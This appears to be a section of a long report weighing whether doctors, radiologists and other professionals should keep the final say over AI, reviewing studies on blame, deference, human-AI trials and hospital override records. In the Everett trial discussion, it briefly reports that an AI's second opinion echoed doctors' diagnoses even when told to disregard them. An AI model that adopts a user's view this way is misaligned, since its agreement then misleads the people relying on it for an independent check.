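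Patients seem to react in the same way, but less strongly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. People's willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 if the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.16 if it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis, and 3.32 if it said the doctor used AI only for administration. They also rated doctors who used AI as slightly less competent, trustworthy and empathetic. Administrative use lowered the ratings too, so people can't have been objecting only to a machine making medical decisions.

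In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, however, most focus group participants said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and many took it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. These participants were thinking about doctors they knew, which may explain the difference. They also knew what the researchers were asking about, whereas each person in the advertising experiment saw only one version and had no reason to compare it with another.

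How an AI is used also affects what people think of the expert. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine they were patients and watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. They thought less of the technician after a mistake, even when an AI caught it and the scan succeeded. But they thought the technician more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help. People may see asking for help as a weakness but automatic checking as part of the hospital's routine.

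A doctor who wanted to protect her legal position and her reputation would probably form her own view, check it against the AI and agree with the AI. Mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly if she had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag, and colleagues thought better of a doctor who used AI for verification. This routine may also be good for patients, since a doctor who has already formed a view is less likely to follow a bad recommendation. But it only helps patients if she is willing to change her mind when the AI is more likely to be right.

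### Who takes the blame for a shared mistake

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Across four experiments, about 1,800 participants read about a bank employee who worked with either an AI or a second employee. The team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and the description didn't indicate which of the two had caused it. Participants assigned the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI.

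This happened even when participants imagined that they were the employee. They saw the AI as less autonomous than a person, which seems to explain why they held the human more responsible. A loan officer could therefore get more of the blame for a decision she shares with an AI than for one she shares with a colleague.

An AI can't be a defendant, so the law makes it harder still to leave the blame with the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% of participants gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again among the victim, the AI's user and the company that had deployed it. Participants moved some of the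 AI's share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The users in these stories were not professionals overseeing an AI, but the result suggests that blame won't automatically pass to the company that supplied the system.

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little power to control. The term comes from the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. In a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Elish argues that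 because the autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, the only possible failure left was the human pilot. *Unsafe at any AUC* applies the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and takes the blame when it recommends a dangerous medicine.

A professional is a moral crumple zone when she is blamed for a result she had little control over. An insurance doctor who has about a second to approve each denial is in that position. A radiologist who has ten minutes to study a scan and dismisses a correct flag has real control over the result, and it may be fair to blame her. Elish's argument gives professionals a reason to refuse the final say when it comes without the time, information or authority to use it properly. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, doctors described a milder version of the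 problem. They expected to be held responsible for systems whose design they didn't control, and one wanted developers to share the responsibility but doubted that they would.

### Ethical arguments that would survive a better AI

If the AI were always more accurate than the professional, some of the ethical arguments for a human decision would fail, but others would be just as strong.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a *responsibility gap* in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may no longer be able to do either, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Requiring a person to make the final decision seems to close the gap. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues similarly that responsibility requires an agent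 who understands moral norms and acts consciously, so a clinician can't transfer it to an AI. Many patients seem to agree, including one in the prostate cancer study who said of responsibility, "There has to be a physician behind it."

The best reply is that somebody can take responsibility without making each decision. Hospitals use machines to count blood cells, and the hospital is responsible for a wrong count even though no doctor recounted the cells. A hospital could also agree in advance to take responsibility for every error a diagnostic AI makes. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2025 that the problem with AI is often an abundance of responsible parties rather than a lack of them. For a discriminatory loan decision, for example, the bank, the software vendor and the loan officer could all bear some responsibility. A contract or a law could settle how they share it.

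Adding a person does not close the responsibility gap if that person can't control the result. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone and choose an action whenever it got into trouble. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Those with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. People with two options felt as responsible as those with six, but accuracy improved only when the AI left no choice. Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, which Faas and colleagues say requires a person to have contributed to the outcome and to have understood enough about the decision. If so, the responsibility gap supports giving a professional the final say only when she has a real choice.

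*Answerability* is the duty to give reasons for a decision to the person it affects. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports the argument that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning to a patient or an authority. A patient who is told she can't have an operation, for example, may want to understand the decision and challenge it.

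A critic could reply that people often give unreliable explanations too, because they come up with respectable reasons after they have decided. A doctor who follows an AI can also honestly say that it is right more often than she is. This is a good reason, similar to the one she gives for relying on a laboratory test. Modern language models can explain their recommendations and respond to objections, although their explanations may not reflect how they arrived at the answer.

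Answerability seems to require a person who can change the decision, because someone who can't change it can only relay it to the patient. That person doesn't need to have made the decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that a patient or clinician always be able to ask a human professional to review the AI's diagnosis before anyone acts on it, "regardless of the system's technical performance". The AI would still decide the cases that nobody questioned. The main difficulty is that where doctors are scarce, a review could delay urgent treatment or never happen.

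The argument from values is that an accurate prediction isn't enough to determine what to do. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that a man has a 10% risk of prostate cancer. If he would want a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more, he should decline it, but if his threshold is 5%, he should accept. A better AI could improve the estimate of his risk, but a better estimate wouldn't determine how much he ought to fear cancer.

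This is a good argument for giving the final say to the patient, but a weaker one for giving it to the doctor. Berz says that a doctor's duty when explaining the risks of a treatment is to enable patients to act for themselves. A doctor who replaced the AI's recommendation with her own preferences would ignore the patient's values as much as the AI did. An AI could also ask the patient what matters to him. The doctor's claim to the final say therefore depends on whether she is better than the AI at helping him work that out, which she may well be if he is frightened or has never thought about it.

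The argument is weaker outside medicine. A loan applicant's values don't affect whether she will repay, and a defendant's wish to go home doesn't settle whether a judge should grant bail. Someone has to decide how many people a court should detain to prevent one crime, but a legislature could make that choice once instead of leaving it to each judge.

### Ethical arguments that depend on accuracy

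If a professional knows that an AI is more accurate than she is, she may have a duty to follow it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites Bjerring and Busch's argument that a practitioner who knows of a more reliable source should treat it as an expert and align her conclusions with it. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* reaches a similar conclusion about AI that detects skin cancer. Doctors ought to act on the best information available, so those who regard the AI as the expert will find it hard to justify ignoring it.

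The strictest argument for deferring to AI is a view that Lange (2025) calls AI preemptionism and rejects in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. It holds that the AI's answer should replace the professional's own reasons rather than be weighed against them, because any compromise with a less reliable opinion makes mistakes more likely.

A calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes/no cases and a doctor in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 260 times, with the AI right in 180 of those cases and the doctor in 80. If the doctor can't tell which 80 those are, she should follow the AI every time. If she overrode it in a random half of the disagreements, she would correct 40 errors and introduce 90.

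Often, though, the doctor does have some idea of which cases are hers. Lange therefore argues that the AI's answer should be one reason among others, although a strong one. The professional should normally defer, but she should hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The case is outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
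- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- She has evidence of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The last of these covers broken-leg cases. The third may not need a human, since a hospital could run two different AI systems and send a doctor only the cases where the two disagree.

Lange's rule is sensible, but the professional has to judge whether one of the exceptions applies. Nearly every patient has some detail the AI might not have considered, so a doctor who wants to decide for herself could almost always find an exception. Even a sincere doctor might do this without realising it. Whether the rule leads to better decisions than complete deference depends on *q*, the share of her overrides that are correct, and no philosophical argument can establish *q*.

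Berz also points out that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. Even if it does better overall, it may do worse for patients who have rare conditions or come from groups that were scarce in its training data. An excellent specialist may therefore be right to disagree with an AI that most of her colleagues should follow. But doctors who overrate themselves will also believe they are the exception, so a doctor's record on similar cases would be much better evidence than her confidence.

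Other objections are about more than accuracy. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* argues that accepting an AI as an authority would put practical success ahead of medicine's traditional aim of scientific understanding. Such understanding matters for research, but a patient with a suspicious mole would probably prefer the more accurate diagnosis to the better understood one. *Limits of trust in medical AI* argues that patients' trust would shift from their doctors to AI systems. That could be a loss if patients became less willing to confide in their doctors, but it would be odd to give them worse advice in order to preserve that trust.

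A professional can have a duty to defer to an AI and still have the final say. A judge has the authority to ignore a reliable expert witness, but can be wrong to do so. A doctor could likewise be entitled to override an AI in every case, yet be obliged to defer in most of them. Someone who accepts the duty to defer can therefore support human final control as a safeguard against occasional serious failures by the AI.

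That safeguard works only if professionals can still recognise a failure. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that the person checking an AI may gradually get worse at catching its errors, and says hospitals must maintain pathologists' expertise even as AI handles more of the work. Lange thinks deferring conditionally would help, because experts would have to keep looking for reasons to disagree. This is also an argument about accuracy, since it holds only if the AI will sometimes do worse than a skilled person, perhaps after a software update or when a hospital buys a new scanner.

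However, doctors can stay in practice by reading some cases unaided, without those readings determining patients' care. If they practised on real decisions, any bad overrides would harm today's patients, while most of the benefit would go to future patients. A hospital that compared the practice readings and the AI's answers with the eventual diagnoses could also find out whether the AI had started to fail.

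## Controlled experiments comparing professionals, AI and the two together

Researchers compared experts with formulas long before modern AI. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as which students would succeed or which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

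In most of these studies, clinicians did not see the formula's prediction before deciding. The studies show that a simple rule can beat an expert, but a clinician who followed the rule except when they knew a rare, decisive fact it left out might have done better than either the rule or the expert alone.

### The pooled results

Two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how well people decide after seeing an AI's output. The first, from 2024, combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

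The measure *g* puts results from different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread:

*g* ≈ (average for the combination − average for the comparison) / standard deviation

Researchers also apply a small correction when there are few participants. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the human and AI together scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone.

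The average covers two kinds of experiment with opposite results. The person and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the person (*g* = −0.54), but better than the person alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46). One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI tend to lack that skill, so they reject too many of its correct answers.

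Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the 2024 analysis found losses on tasks where people made decisions and gains where they created content. The losses are more relevant here because diagnosing a patient and refusing a loan are both decisions. But Recchia and colleagues also note that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no clear overall loss or gain.

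The second meta-analysis, from October 2026, covers only generative AI and uses almost entirely different studies. It found the same pattern in 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). On the same hypothetical test, they would score 5.3 points higher and 3.5 points lower, respectively.

These two figures come from different sets of experiments, so they can't be combined to show both what AI adds and what people take away. The comparison with the better party uses only 54 experiments. Researchers may be more likely to measure AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make these experiments unrepresentative. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20.

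Comparing the combination with the better performer is also slightly harsh. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher in a given experiment by luck, and the combination has to beat that score. This could make the combination appear to do worse than the better performer when the two are close, but it probably matters little when the AI is far ahead.

A more serious problem is how much the results vary. Statisticians measure this with *I*², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. *I*² was about 93% for the comparison with people alone and 94% for the comparison with the better party. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.7% for the 2024 analysis. The average is therefore a poor guide to the result at any particular hospital or bank. It also combines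 gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, and a tool that helps people write faster may be no use for deciding whether to dismiss a lung-clot alert.

Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Workers recruited through online platforms gained less than other participants, so online experiments may understate how much professionals benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because experiments that differed in one of these respects often differed in others.

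*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently do better than AI alone in studies that tested clinicians, AI and the two together. AI improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%.

### Doctors who consult a language model

In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. Graders scored each answer on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 scored much higher than either group when the researchers prompted it themselves.

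Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve on the 2024 trial using the same cases and scoring system. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. Seventy doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others answered first and could then revise their answer. The table gives median scores for the 2024 trial and average scores for the later one.

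| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working for the improvement. This is plausible, because AI alone did about equally well in the two trials. But only 8% of the doctors in the later trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one, so some of the improvement may have come from more experience with it.

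The difference between doctors with AI and AI alone was small enough to be due to chance, but the doctors' final say may still have lowered the score. The AI-alone score came from only 30 answers, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect differences of about 10 points between the two ways of using AI. The AI's score may also have been slightly too low, because the AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

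Everett and colleagues also found that seeing a doctor's diagnoses can influence an AI's second opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it could see her initial answers, compared with 3% when it could not. The AI sometimes followed the doctor despite instructions to disregard her answers. A doctor who types in her diagnosis and asks whether the AI agrees may therefore learn little from its agreement.

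More recent models have not closed the gap between assisted doctors and AI alone. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect patients. For each case, at least three physicians rated how much each possible action would help or harm the patient. A later version of the paper adds a randomised trial from April 2026, in which 101 US doctors each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked.

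The main score combined two measures. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of all appropriate actions that the plan included. Wu and colleagues gave more weight to actions with serious consequences, then combined the measures in the *F1* score:

*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan that contains no mistakes but only half of what the patient needs has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its *F1* is 0.67. This heavy penalty for omissions seems right for these cases, since omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors when Wu and colleagues tested AI systems alone.

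Doctors scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans.

Wu and colleagues then calculated how the doctors would have scored if they had kept everything in their own plans and added every recommendation GPT-5.4 made. These merged plans scored higher than the doctors' actual plans. They also scored higher than GPT-5.4's recommendations alone, so the doctors must have known useful things that GPT-5.4 had not given them.

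Doctors can override an AI's plan by adding to it or by leaving parts of it out. The merged plans kept the doctors' additions and restored what they had left out. These plans were better than both the doctors' plans and the AI's, so the additions helped on balance and the omissions hurt.

The merged plans may not have beaten GPT-5.4 if it had written a complete plan itself. Wu and colleagues scored it on what it had told the doctors in these conversations, and a doctor who asked a narrow question would have received a narrow answer. Experts also rated only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost, so a plan with several unnecessary but harmless tests would look better in this study than in a busy clinic. Some omissions may also have been harmless, because a doctor might leave routine advice out of a written plan and still give it to the patient.

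### Why the results depend on who is stronger

Rare diseases are a hard test for doctors because most will never have seen a particular one. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined several language models into a system that screens for rare diseases, diagnoses them, recommends treatment and predicts patients' outcomes. They tested it on 1,287 past cases, 371 of them rare diseases, with 23 doctors from 10 hospitals. The doctors worked through each case first without the system and then with its output.

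The strictest measure counted a rare case as a success only if every stage was right. The system alone succeeded in 21.3% of the 371 rare cases (about 79 patients), doctors with its help in 10.0% (about 37), and doctors without it in 0.8% (about 3). The help clearly improved the doctors' results, but they still succeeded less than half as often as the system alone.

Requiring every stage to be right makes the differences look larger than they are at any one stage. If the stages were independent, someone with an 80% chance of getting each of five stages right would get all five right only about a third of the time. At the first stage, the system recognised 78% of the rare diseases, assisted doctors 57% and unaided doctors 37%.

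The success rates also leave out false alarms, since they cover only patients who had a rare disease. Overall accuracy at the first stage was between 76% and 83% for all three groups. Together with the recognition rates, this implies that the system wrongly flagged at least 15% of patients without a rare disease, compared with at most 8% for unaided doctors.

In a clinic where 50 of every 1,000 patients had a rare disease, the system alone would find about 21 more of those 50 than the doctors would, but raise at least 73 more false alarms. Using it in place of the doctors would be worthwhile only if missing a rare disease were more than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing one may well be that bad, since patients often wait years for a diagnosis.

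Doctors used the advice fairly well, judging by how their own answers changed. At the first stage, they corrected 49.8% of their wrong answers with the system's help and changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. But they had been much less accurate than the system, so correcting about half of their errors still left them well behind it. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors may have stuck to their first answers or distrusted surprising advice, but tested neither explanation. Having to commit to an answer first can't fully explain the gap, because doctors in Everett's trial who did the same finished only a few points behind the AI.

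Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, show how much the comparison depends on which doctor takes part. They gave 82 difficult hormone-related cases to an AI called PULSE and to doctors with different levels of experience. The share of cases in which the first-choice diagnosis was correct was:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
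|---|---|
| Residents | 23% |
| Junior specialists | 35% |
| PULSE | 57% |
| Senior specialist | 66% |

Only one senior specialist took part, and their 9-point lead over PULSE could be due to chance. If the lead is real, the pooled results suggest that this specialist might improve on the AI, while the junior specialists would more often do better to follow it. When five junior specialists reviewed PULSE's answers, each corrected 35% to 47% of the cases they had got wrong, although they sometimes adopted its mistakes too. The juniors were especially weak on the rarest diseases, whereas PULSE did not clearly do worse on them. A hospital might therefore give junior doctors more discretion over common conditions than rare ones.

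In some recent comparisons, the AI is much further ahead. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Margondai and colleagues criticised a 2025 preprint from Microsoft because its doctors, who averaged 20%, could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The reference materials in the newer study answer part of that criticism, but doctors can usually also consult specialists.

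These figures compare doctors working without the AI to the AI working alone, so they don't show how doctors would have done if they had seen its answers. The AI was wrong in 17% of the hard cases. If the doctors faced the same cases, they were right where the AI was wrong in at most 17% of them, and the AI was right where they were wrong in at least 47%. A doctor who kept to her own diagnosis in every disagreement would therefore make outcomes much worse than if she had accepted the AI's.

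### How radiologists misjudge an AI's evidence

An experiment with radiologists helps explain why professionals can fail to benefit from good AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists estimate from chest X-rays how likely patients were to have various conditions. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray but was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

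The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's estimates did not. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI's confidence was high and reduced it when its confidence was low. Radiologists with the history had information the AI lacked, so combining their judgment with the AI's estimates should have worked well.

Because the radiologists gave probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues could compare their answers with the best use of the evidence. They found that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image.

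A simplified version of the calculation shows how these errors interact. Let *L* be how many times more likely the AI's output is when the disease is present than when it is absent, given what the radiologist has already seen. Let *b* be the weight she gives to this evidence, where 1 is correct. Then:

new odds = own odds × *L*<sup>*b*</sup>

Suppose she estimates from her own reading that the chance of pneumonia is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI flags the scan. If the AI has detected something she missed, *L* might be 9, and the odds should rise to 9 to 4, a 69% chance. If she gives the AI only half the proper weight, so that *b* is 0.5, the odds rise only threefold, to a 43% chance, and she might dismiss a flag she should have confirmed.

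But the AI may have reacted to the same faint shadow that she has already taken into account. In that case its flag adds little, so *L* might be only 2, and the correct answer is 33%. If she treats the flag as independent evidence, she uses 9 instead. Even if she gives it only half the weight independent evidence deserves, she arrives at 43%, which is now too high.

The same radiologist can therefore trust the AI too little on one scan and too much on the next. Telling her to trust it more would improve her reading of the first scan but worsen her reading of the second. Telling her what the AI's prediction is based on would be more useful, because she could then judge whether it adds anything to what she has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a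 radiologist assisted by the AI.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a language model did better than people or the model did alone. The participants, who were not professionals, may have succeeded mainly through a simple method, answering the questions they knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. On factual questions, they were less likely to be right if they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. The method works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage should shrink as models improve.

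### When wrong advice misleads experts

Experts can also follow an AI when they shouldn't, an error called automation bias. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) studied this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. Some saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, some saw the AI's notes highlighting important readings, and some saw both or neither.

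The researchers measured performance by how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The researchers summarise these results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

A result more than 100% worse means that participants rated emergencies lower than other cases on average. Suppose that, without AI, they rated emergencies 4 points higher. A 60% improvement would widen that gap to 6.4 points, while a result 110% worse would put emergencies 0.4 points below the other cases. Participants often found the cases with misleading predictions easy without the AI, so the predictions led them to misjudge cases they already knew how to judge.

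Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made little difference, and participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and explanations in the form of pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not solve the problem. In the pooled results, however, explanations were associated with larger gains from AI on average. Both findings could be true if explanations make people more willing to follow the AI, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong.

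Checking the answer doesn't always help either. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. They knew the AI was right most of the time, which may have led them to look for evidence that supported its answers. They were not experts in the subjects, though, and a doctor would probably have been better at spotting a false medical claim.

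The nurse study shows that a person with the final say may be a poor safeguard against an AI's worst errors. It does not show that removing the person would be safer, because an AI acting alone would have made the same wrong predictions. The study also can't tell us how often such errors happen, because Morey and colleagues deliberately included cases in which the AI did badly. Most of their participants were also still students. To estimate the overall effect on a hospital ward, we would need to know how often the AI misleads nurses and how much harm follows.

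Underweighting good advice and following bad advice can both result from being unable to tell when the AI is right. In Everett's trial, for example, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the cases where doctors saw the AI second and fell in 12. A doctor who followed the AI more often could avoid rejecting many of its correct answers, but she would also accept more of its wrong ones.

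### What these experiments leave out

Almost all of the medical trials used written cases. A doctor reading one can't notice that the patient seems frightened, press on a sore abdomen or call a relative. The doctor and the AI usually have the same text, so the doctor has almost no chance to discover a decisive fact that the AI lacks. This probably makes overriding the AI look less useful than it is in a clinic. The radiologists' improvement when they saw the clinical history suggests that extra information can matter a great deal.

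Written cases also help the AI because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and put them in order, which is a large part of diagnosis. In Microsoft's simulations, the AI had to ask for information and still did much better than the doctors, so its advantage can't depend entirely on being given a summary. But simulated patients, unlike some real ones, answer clearly and remember which medications they take.

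Each trial also needs an answer key. This is simple enough when a later test has confirmed the diagnosis, but treatment plans are harder to mark. Wu and colleagues used ratings from experts, most of them specialists with experience in academic hospitals. A family doctor who sensibly left out a test because the patient couldn't travel to the hospital might have lost marks. Language models had also produced the list of actions that the experts rated, so a doctor might have received no credit for a good idea that was not on the list.

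Nobody in these trials had to answer for the result, so the trials can't show how fear of a lawsuit changes the way doctors use an AI's advice. Doctors in Everett's trial averaged more than 10 minutes per case and were told to put quality before quantity. A tired doctor with a full waiting room might follow the AI more often, or ignore it because she has no time to read its advice.

Higher scores on written cases may not mean healthier patients. In a trial in real primary care clinics, an AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026). The trial may have missed a real benefit, because many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician decides, and some benefits of a better decision take years to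 appear.

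## Hospital records of radiologists who overrule AI

Hospitals that use AI have records of what happened when radiologists disagreed with it. These records avoid some weaknesses of trials with written cases, because the patients are real and the radiologist can see the whole scan and has to answer for the report. Their main weakness is that it is often hard to establish who was right. Several hospitals have studied one task in detail, the detection of blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. A scan either shows a clot or doesn't, so *d*(2*q* − 1) gives the effect of giving radiologists the final say, compared with using AI alone.

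### Disagreements at Northwell Health

A study at Northwell Health, a network of hospitals in New York, compared radiologists' reports with the results of Aidoc software that flags suspected blood clots in the lungs. The study, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, covers 32,501 scans from September 2021 to February 2023. The radiologists knew the software's results when they wrote their reports. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the radiologists and the software agreed in 97.8% of scans. Specialists in chest imaging reviewed the rest and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

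So *d* is about 2.2% and *q* is 88.7%, and the formula gives a gain of 1.7 percentage points. By overruling the AI, the radiologists gave about 550 more correct answers than it would have given alone.

The respiratory-care magazine RT reports that 483 of the clots came to light only because a radiologist disagreed with a negative AI result. Together with the published percentages, this implies roughly the following counts:

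| What the radiologist did | Overrides | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed a clot the AI had not flagged | 540 | 483 (90%) | 55 |
| Dismissed a clot the AI had flagged | 170 | 145 (86%) | 25 |

Most of the benefit of overruling the AI came from the added diagnoses. Radiologists found 483 clots that the AI had missed, which were 15% of all confirmed clots.

The case for the dismissals is weaker. Dismissals that are right 85.6% of the time do more good than harm only if a missed clot is less than about six times as bad as a needless treatment. They therefore helped patients if a missed clot is four times as bad, as assumed earlier, but hurt them if it is 19 times as bad. Even then, the added diagnoses made the radiologists' final say clearly beneficial overall.

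But the disputed clots were probably less dangerous than most. RT quotes Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who presented the research, as saying that agreement was highest for acute clots and those in the central arteries, which are the most urgent and most likely to kill. Missing a disputed clot may therefore be less harmful than the death rates for untreated clots suggest.

Goldberg-Stein also said that radiologists who had the AI's results found 99.2% of clots. That figure is probably too high, because the specialists reviewed only disagreements. If the radiologist and the AI both missed a clot, the scan would have counted as correctly cleared. Such misses don't affect the comparison with AI alone.

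### Why an earlier report gave 77%

The radiologists' success rate was much lower when Goldberg-Stein presented the study at a conference in December 2024. Carey reports in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* that they were right in 545 of 708 disagreements, or 77%. The number of scans and the overall rate of agreement matched those in the published study, so the difference must come from how the researchers classified the disagreements.

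The conference figures imply that the AI alone found about 95 clots and the radiologists alone about 390. In the published version, these numbers are about 25 and 483. Neither Carey nor the coverage of the published paper explains the revision. The specialists may have changed some verdicts, but that can't fully explain the change, because the number of AI flags that radiologists had dismissed also fell, from about 250 to about 170. The researchers probably also corrected their records of what some radiologists or the AI had originally concluded.

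With the conference figures, giving radiologists the final say still improves accuracy, but by 1.2 points instead of 1.7. The radiologists would have been right in only 63% of their dismissals, so the dismissals would do more good than harm only if a missed clot were less than 1.7 times as bad as a needless treatment. The published figures deserve more weight because they are later, but anyone using them to argue that radiologists should feel free to dismiss flags should know how much the figures changed.

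### Fewer rejected flags over time

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at a large academic health system from 2012 to 2024. They had more scans than Northwell but no expert verdicts on them. Eight sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. In the first year after introduction, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. When the AI flagged no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of scans throughout.

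At Northwell, the odds of a radiologist disagreeing with the AI also fell, by about 8% each quarter, according to Williams, Gandomi and colleagues in *Sociodemographic disparities in diagnostic discordance between radiologists and a commercial AI algorithm*. Disagreement was more common for patients over 65 and for Black patients. Williams and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias in the algorithm, but it could also mean that radiologists made more mistakes with these patients or that the patients' scans were harder to read.

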